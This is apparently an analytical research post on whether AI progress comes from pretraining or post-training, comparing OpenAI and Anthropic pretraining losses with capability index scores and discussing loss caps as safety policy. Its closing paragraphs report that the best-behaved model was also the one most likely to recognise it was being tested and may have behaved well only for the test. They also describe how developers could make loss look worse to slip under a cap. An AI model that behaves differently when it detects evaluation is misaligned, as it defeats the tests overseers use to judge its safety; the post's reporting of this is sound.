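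Pass@k could help settle whether fine-tuning gave text-davinci-003 a new programming ability. The model, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, solved more than twice as many of HumanEval's programming problems as its base model, code-davinci-002. If the base model can solve nearly all the same problems within a hundred attempts, RLHF and the supervised training before it mainly made an existing skill more reliable. If it cannot, that would be some of the best evidence that fine-tuning gave a 2022 model a new ability.

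DeepSeek's later work on R1 more closely resembles RLHF. The last stage of R1's training rewarded correct reasoning and, in the final 400 of its 1,700 steps, also used scores from reward models for helpfulness and safety. R1 improved most on two tests that measure how much a judge likes its answers, rising from 62.1 to 87.6 percent on one and from 75.6 to 92.3 percent on the other. Its AIME score rose from 78.1 to 79.8.

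## What do the laboratories' own pretraining records show?

Experiments on reinforcement learning usually start from one base model and measure the effect of further training. For years, outsiders had no comparable data on how much the base models were improving. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. Kaplan replied on 4 December with the pretraining losses of Anthropic's Claude models.

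Both were writing about safety policy. Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on limits based partly on loss, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He acknowledges that the figures help OpenAI's competitors. But his thesis that other methods mostly harness what pretraining supplies is also about where ability comes from, and we can check part of it against the two records.

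### OpenAI's record

OpenAI measured every model on the same code, taken from its own codebase and held out of training. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on both companies' charts, gives many of the values. The last column below converts each loss L into e^(−L), the probability the model typically gave to the actual next token.

| Base model | Date | Loss | Typical probability |
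|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

We can't tell from this record what made ChatGPT better than GPT-3, because it starts with the model after GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives GPT-3 a loss of 2.00, but the record's losses are for code, and that one is for ordinary web text, which is much harder to predict.

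OpenAI could still test GPT-3 on the same code, but the result would probably exaggerate the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, because GPT-3.5's training data included far more code.

### An index of ability

To compare loss with ability, Kaplan uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The public index, from Epoch AI, puts models that took different tests on one scale. It assumes that each model has a single overall capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a:

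expected score = σ( a · (C − D) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which also converts a gap between two reward-model scores into a preference. A program finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, a model with an index of 127 should score about 21 percent, and a model with an index of 149 about 71 percent.

Epoch AI sets the size of a point by convention, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scaling all other scores to match. A model at 149 is therefore not 17 percent more capable than one at 127, and ten points near the bottom of the scale don't necessarily represent the same difference in capability as ten near the top.

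### Equal loss, unequal ability

Several pairs of models have almost the same pretraining loss and very different scores.

| Model | Loss | AECI | Epoch AI's public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 142 |

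Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the usual name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The OpenAI and Anthropic losses can't be compared because each company tested on its own code, but the ability scores can be, and the two versions of the index agree to within about two points. Epoch AI's error ranges are wide for the older models (118 to 131 for GPT-4o), but o1's range of 140 to 144 is entirely above GPT-4o's.

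GPT-4o and o1 offer the clearest comparison. OpenAI has not said which base model each product uses, but AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* guesses from their prices and knowledge cutoffs that o1 is GPT-4o with reasoning training added. Their identical losses are consistent with that. If so, post-training raised the score by about 15 points without a change in the base model.

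The comparison with o3 may not isolate the effect of reasoning training, because AI Futures Project thinks the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was built on a different base model, GPT-4.1. The slightly lower loss of 0.902 is consistent with this. Epoch AI scores GPT-4.1 at 137. If GPT-4.1 was the base, reasoning training added about 9 points to it. Neither reasoning training nor pretraining loss on this code explains the other roughly 9 points between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

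Epoch AI also tested o1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at settings that encourage long reasoning, so some of their advantage comes from extra computation per answer.

Lower loss does help. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had reasoning training, so comparing them is a fair test of a better base model. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower and its index is about 10 points higher. That was a large gain, but it took a much bigger model, perhaps five times the size by AI Futures Project's estimate, and the training that turned GPT-4o into o1 produced a larger gain.

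Kaplan uses these figures to show that a limit on loss between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

Pachocki could reply that o1's training harnessed abilities GPT-4o's base already had. The records can't show whether it did. Testing this requires experiments that give the base model many attempts at each problem, and their results are mixed. The records do rule out that harnessing is a minor finishing step, since it produced a larger gain on this scale than the move to OpenAI's largest base model of the time.

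The same index offers some indirect evidence about 2022. Epoch AI gives the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT a score of 105 and GPT-3.5 a score of 119. Both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, but they had different base models. The 14-point gap, about as large as the one between GPT-4o and o1, is consistent with the benchmark results that favoured GPT-3.5's new base. It is weak evidence on its own, because the error ranges overlap (80 to 112 for InstructGPT and 104 to 122 for GPT-3.5).

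### Three flat years

OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, except with GPT-4.5. Over the same period, the company's best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to 152. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

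That is probably right about the products but slightly unfair to the pretraining teams. A company that reaches the same loss with a smaller network or less compute has improved its pretraining, but the loss curve won't show it. A cheaper base model also makes long reinforcement learning runs and long answers affordable. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would reveal such savings, but OpenAI has not published one.

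Anthropic's three Sonnet models in the table, which span June 2024 to February 2025, also show no change in loss, but their score rose by about 10 points. Claude 3.6 gained about 3 of those points before Anthropic had released any model with extended reasoning, so not all of the improvement came from reasoning.

### The fall in 2026

After the flat years, the loss began to fall much faster. Cotra and Denain of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The lines meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because there are so few models, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10.

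The slower rate averages two different periods. Most of the early decline, about 0.08, came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The loss then fell by less than 0.01 from GPT-4 to o3, over more than two years. From February to November 2026, at METR's rate, it fell by about 0.12, more than in the previous four years.

Under ordinary scaling, if compute grows by the same factor every year, the avoidable loss falls by a fixed percentage each year, so each drop is smaller than the last. This steeper fall means that compute, or OpenAI's efficiency in using it, began to grow much faster. Looped transformers save too little to be the main cause.

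The models' ability also improved faster than before, but the speedup was much smaller than the one in loss. GPT-5.2 scored 152 on Epoch AI's index in December 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 on AECI, another version of the index, eleven months later. If the two versions are treated as equivalent, that is a gain of about 27 points a year. Epoch AI's usual figure for the frontier is 16.6 points a year, so OpenAI's models improved perhaps 1.6 times as fast as the long-run trend, while their loss fell seven times as fast as before.

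A given fall in loss evidently does not correspond to a fixed gain in ability. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, loss fell by about 0.08 and the index rose by 7 points. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by only 0.028, but the index rose by 10 points. Both scales are partly conventions, so it would be surprising if they changed in proportion.

### Could the bend be an artefact?

Critics have raised three problems with OpenAI's measurements. One, reported by Mowshowitz, is that the chart may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

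If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, for example, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 did would have the same total loss spread over fewer tokens, and its average loss per token would rise from 0.91 to 0.96. If something like this happened and OpenAI didn't correct for it, GPT-4o's base was better than GPT-4's by more than the chart suggests, and the flat years were less flat than they appear. It would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again, this time to one that split the same code into more tokens.

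OpenAI also acknowledges that it had little held-out code to test on, and a small sample can make some models look better by luck. But it tested every model on the same code, which removes much of the luck from the comparison, and a fall of about 0.14 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

Toby Ord's objection is harder to dismiss. He suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measuring on code, since developers now emphasize code more in training than they used to. Adding code to the pretraining mixture lowers the loss on code whether or not the model gets better at anything else. Raschka doesn't dispute the trend, but he expects future pretraining gains to depend on unglamorous decisions such as how much code to include in the mixture. Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artefact but grants that it could be.

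The best evidence against Ord's suspicion comes from other companies' models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the loss of openly available base models on web text, code and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of results correlated strongly, so a model that predicted code well usually predicted the rest well too. That makes it less likely that the fall in OpenAI's loss is confined to code, but OpenAI may have changed its mix of training data more sharply than the developers of those models did. OpenAI could largely settle the matter by publishing the same curve for ordinary prose.

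### Anthropic's record bends less

Anthropic's figures are a useful comparison, though Anthropic tested on code as well.

| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
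| Fable 5.2 | September 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

From Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the loss fell by about 0.018 a year. It fell by 0.025 a year from then to Mythos Preview, and by 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the unreleased model. These rates depend heavily on which models one picks as endpoints, but the loss seems to have been falling a little over twice as fast in 2026 as in Anthropic's early years, with no sign of a sudden sevenfold change.

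If OpenAI had fallen behind and then caught up, that would produce a difference like this. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that any other explanation has to improve on this one. Many people believed that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That date is very close to METR's breakpoint. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary research, and used compute that had been waiting for a working recipe. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but objects that METR's analysis should have included the possibility.

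The rival explanation is that AI systems have begun to speed up pretraining research. Pachocki expects something similar. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes his view that a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing. Both explanations can be partly true, but they predict different things. If OpenAI was catching up on a backlog, its loss should soon fall more slowly as the backlog runs out. The unreleased model from November, at 0.732, shows no slowdown yet.

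Even within Anthropic's table, models with nearly the same loss can differ in ability. Fable 5.1's loss is only 0.002 lower than Fable 5's, but its index is almost 5 points higher. An unreleased Anthropic model from August had nearly the same loss as Fable 5.2 but scored 3.6 points lower.

### How fast does ability rise at a fixed loss?

Ivanov set out to put a number on this for models whose weights are public, so that anyone can measure the base model. He took every open-weight reasoning model with a known base and a score on Epoch AI's index, apart from one that was too large for his machine. That left 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He then fitted this equation:

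index = constant + b · (loss of the base model) + c · (release date)

Ivanov adjusted the losses so that they don't depend on the tokenizer. The main coefficient, c, estimates how much higher a model would score if it came out a year later with an equally good base. He estimated c at 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent interval of 4.8 to 9.0. That is 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight reasoning models improved overall, and his interval for that share is 35 to 75 percent.

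About half of the recent pace of progress would remain if base models stopped getting better at predicting text. Under Pachocki's proposal, a cap on loss could therefore at most halve the speed of progress, provided the result carries over to the leading companies. Ivanov considers that far from certain. A company under such a cap would put all its effort into post-training and longer answers, which no company in his sample had reason to do.

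The release date stands in for everything that changed over time except loss, so the result does not show that half the credit belongs to post-training and half to pretraining. The date covers better reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, fine-tuning on answers from stronger models, training aimed at the benchmarks, and changes to the pretraining data that make a base model easier to train later without lowering its loss. The sample has only nineteen models, and models from the same developer share methods. When Ivanov restricted the data to a single laboratory, the estimate changed more, though 52 percent stayed within the margins of error.

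The sample also begins after reasoning training was introduced, and all 19 models have it, so the rate of 6.9 points a year excludes the gain from adopting it. That gain was about 15 points from GPT-4o to o1.

### A jump or a steeper slope?

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. METR's measure, based on the length of the tasks that models can finish, began growing 40 percent faster in October 2024. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with reasoning models and a growing emphasis on reinforcement learning. The two measures may not be independent evidence, since both rely on programming and mathematics, where automatic checks make reinforcement learning easiest.

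The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist takes the link with reinforcement learning further, dating each laboratory's speed-up from its own adoption of reasoning training. Epoch AI's scores broadly support this, because the companies switched at different times and each one's scores rose sharply when it did. OpenAI's best score rose only 2 or 3 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then 14 points in the seven months to o1. Anthropic's rose from 134 to 142 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Google's rose from 135 to 144 between Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, early in the same year. A common cause such as better chips would not have produced gains that matched each company's timetable so closely.

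But the scores fit a one-time jump at least as well as a lasting increase in the rate of progress. In the twelve months after o1, OpenAI's best score rose by only 10 points, to GPT-5.2's 152. If reasoning training mainly brought a one-time gain, a trend line fitted across the years before and after it would make that gain look like faster growth.

The same argument arose in 2026 over Anthropic's models. METR had plotted their AECI scores with a steeper trend line for the recent ones. On LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew the graph without the trend lines and grouped the models differently. A jump at the release of the much larger Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fits the scores well. dprkay doesn't dispute METR's argument against a jump alone, but a jump plus a moderate speed-up is less alarming than a much steeper line. This jump came from a better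 base model, whereas the one in 2024 came from reasoning training.

### Compute below 10^26 operations

Anthropic's disclosures are evidence that larger budgets alone don't explain the fall in loss. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, in many cases far fewer. That limit is some 320 times the roughly 3 × 10^23 operations used to pretrain GPT-3, a large increase but smaller than outsiders had generally assumed.

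Kaplan attributes recent gains more to better algorithms than to larger training runs. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in one run. This matters to lawmakers because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use that threshold to define frontier models.

The figure covers single training runs. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies use so much of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A model that learns from text written by a larger model benefits from compute not counted in its own total. "Better algorithms" here includes architecture, data and training settings, and neither company has said how much each contributed.

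### Loss as a target

These records are informative partly because nobody had a reason to distort them. Kaplan warns that a limit based on loss would give developers a reason, and that they can make a model's loss look worse with almost no downside. They could change how the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, declines at the end of pretraining, add other objectives to next-token prediction, or leave the test text in a format the model isn't used to. The model might still be just as good after reinforcement learning. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite loss on any text containing a Z but could still be extremely capable.

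Changes of the same kind, made for innocent reasons, could already have affected the published curves. Mowshowitz places the start of the drop between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3. If OpenAI changed how it ends pretraining between those two models, that may explain some of the drop.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that companies forced to stop improving pretraining would probably run much heavier reinforcement learning on smaller base models, which he thinks would be more dangerous. Anthropic put four models of increasing size through post-training together and scored their misbehaviour in automated tests, where lower is better. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67. The same kind of training seems to have improved behaviour more in the better base models. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, and Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognize that it was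 being tested, so it may have behaved better only for the test.
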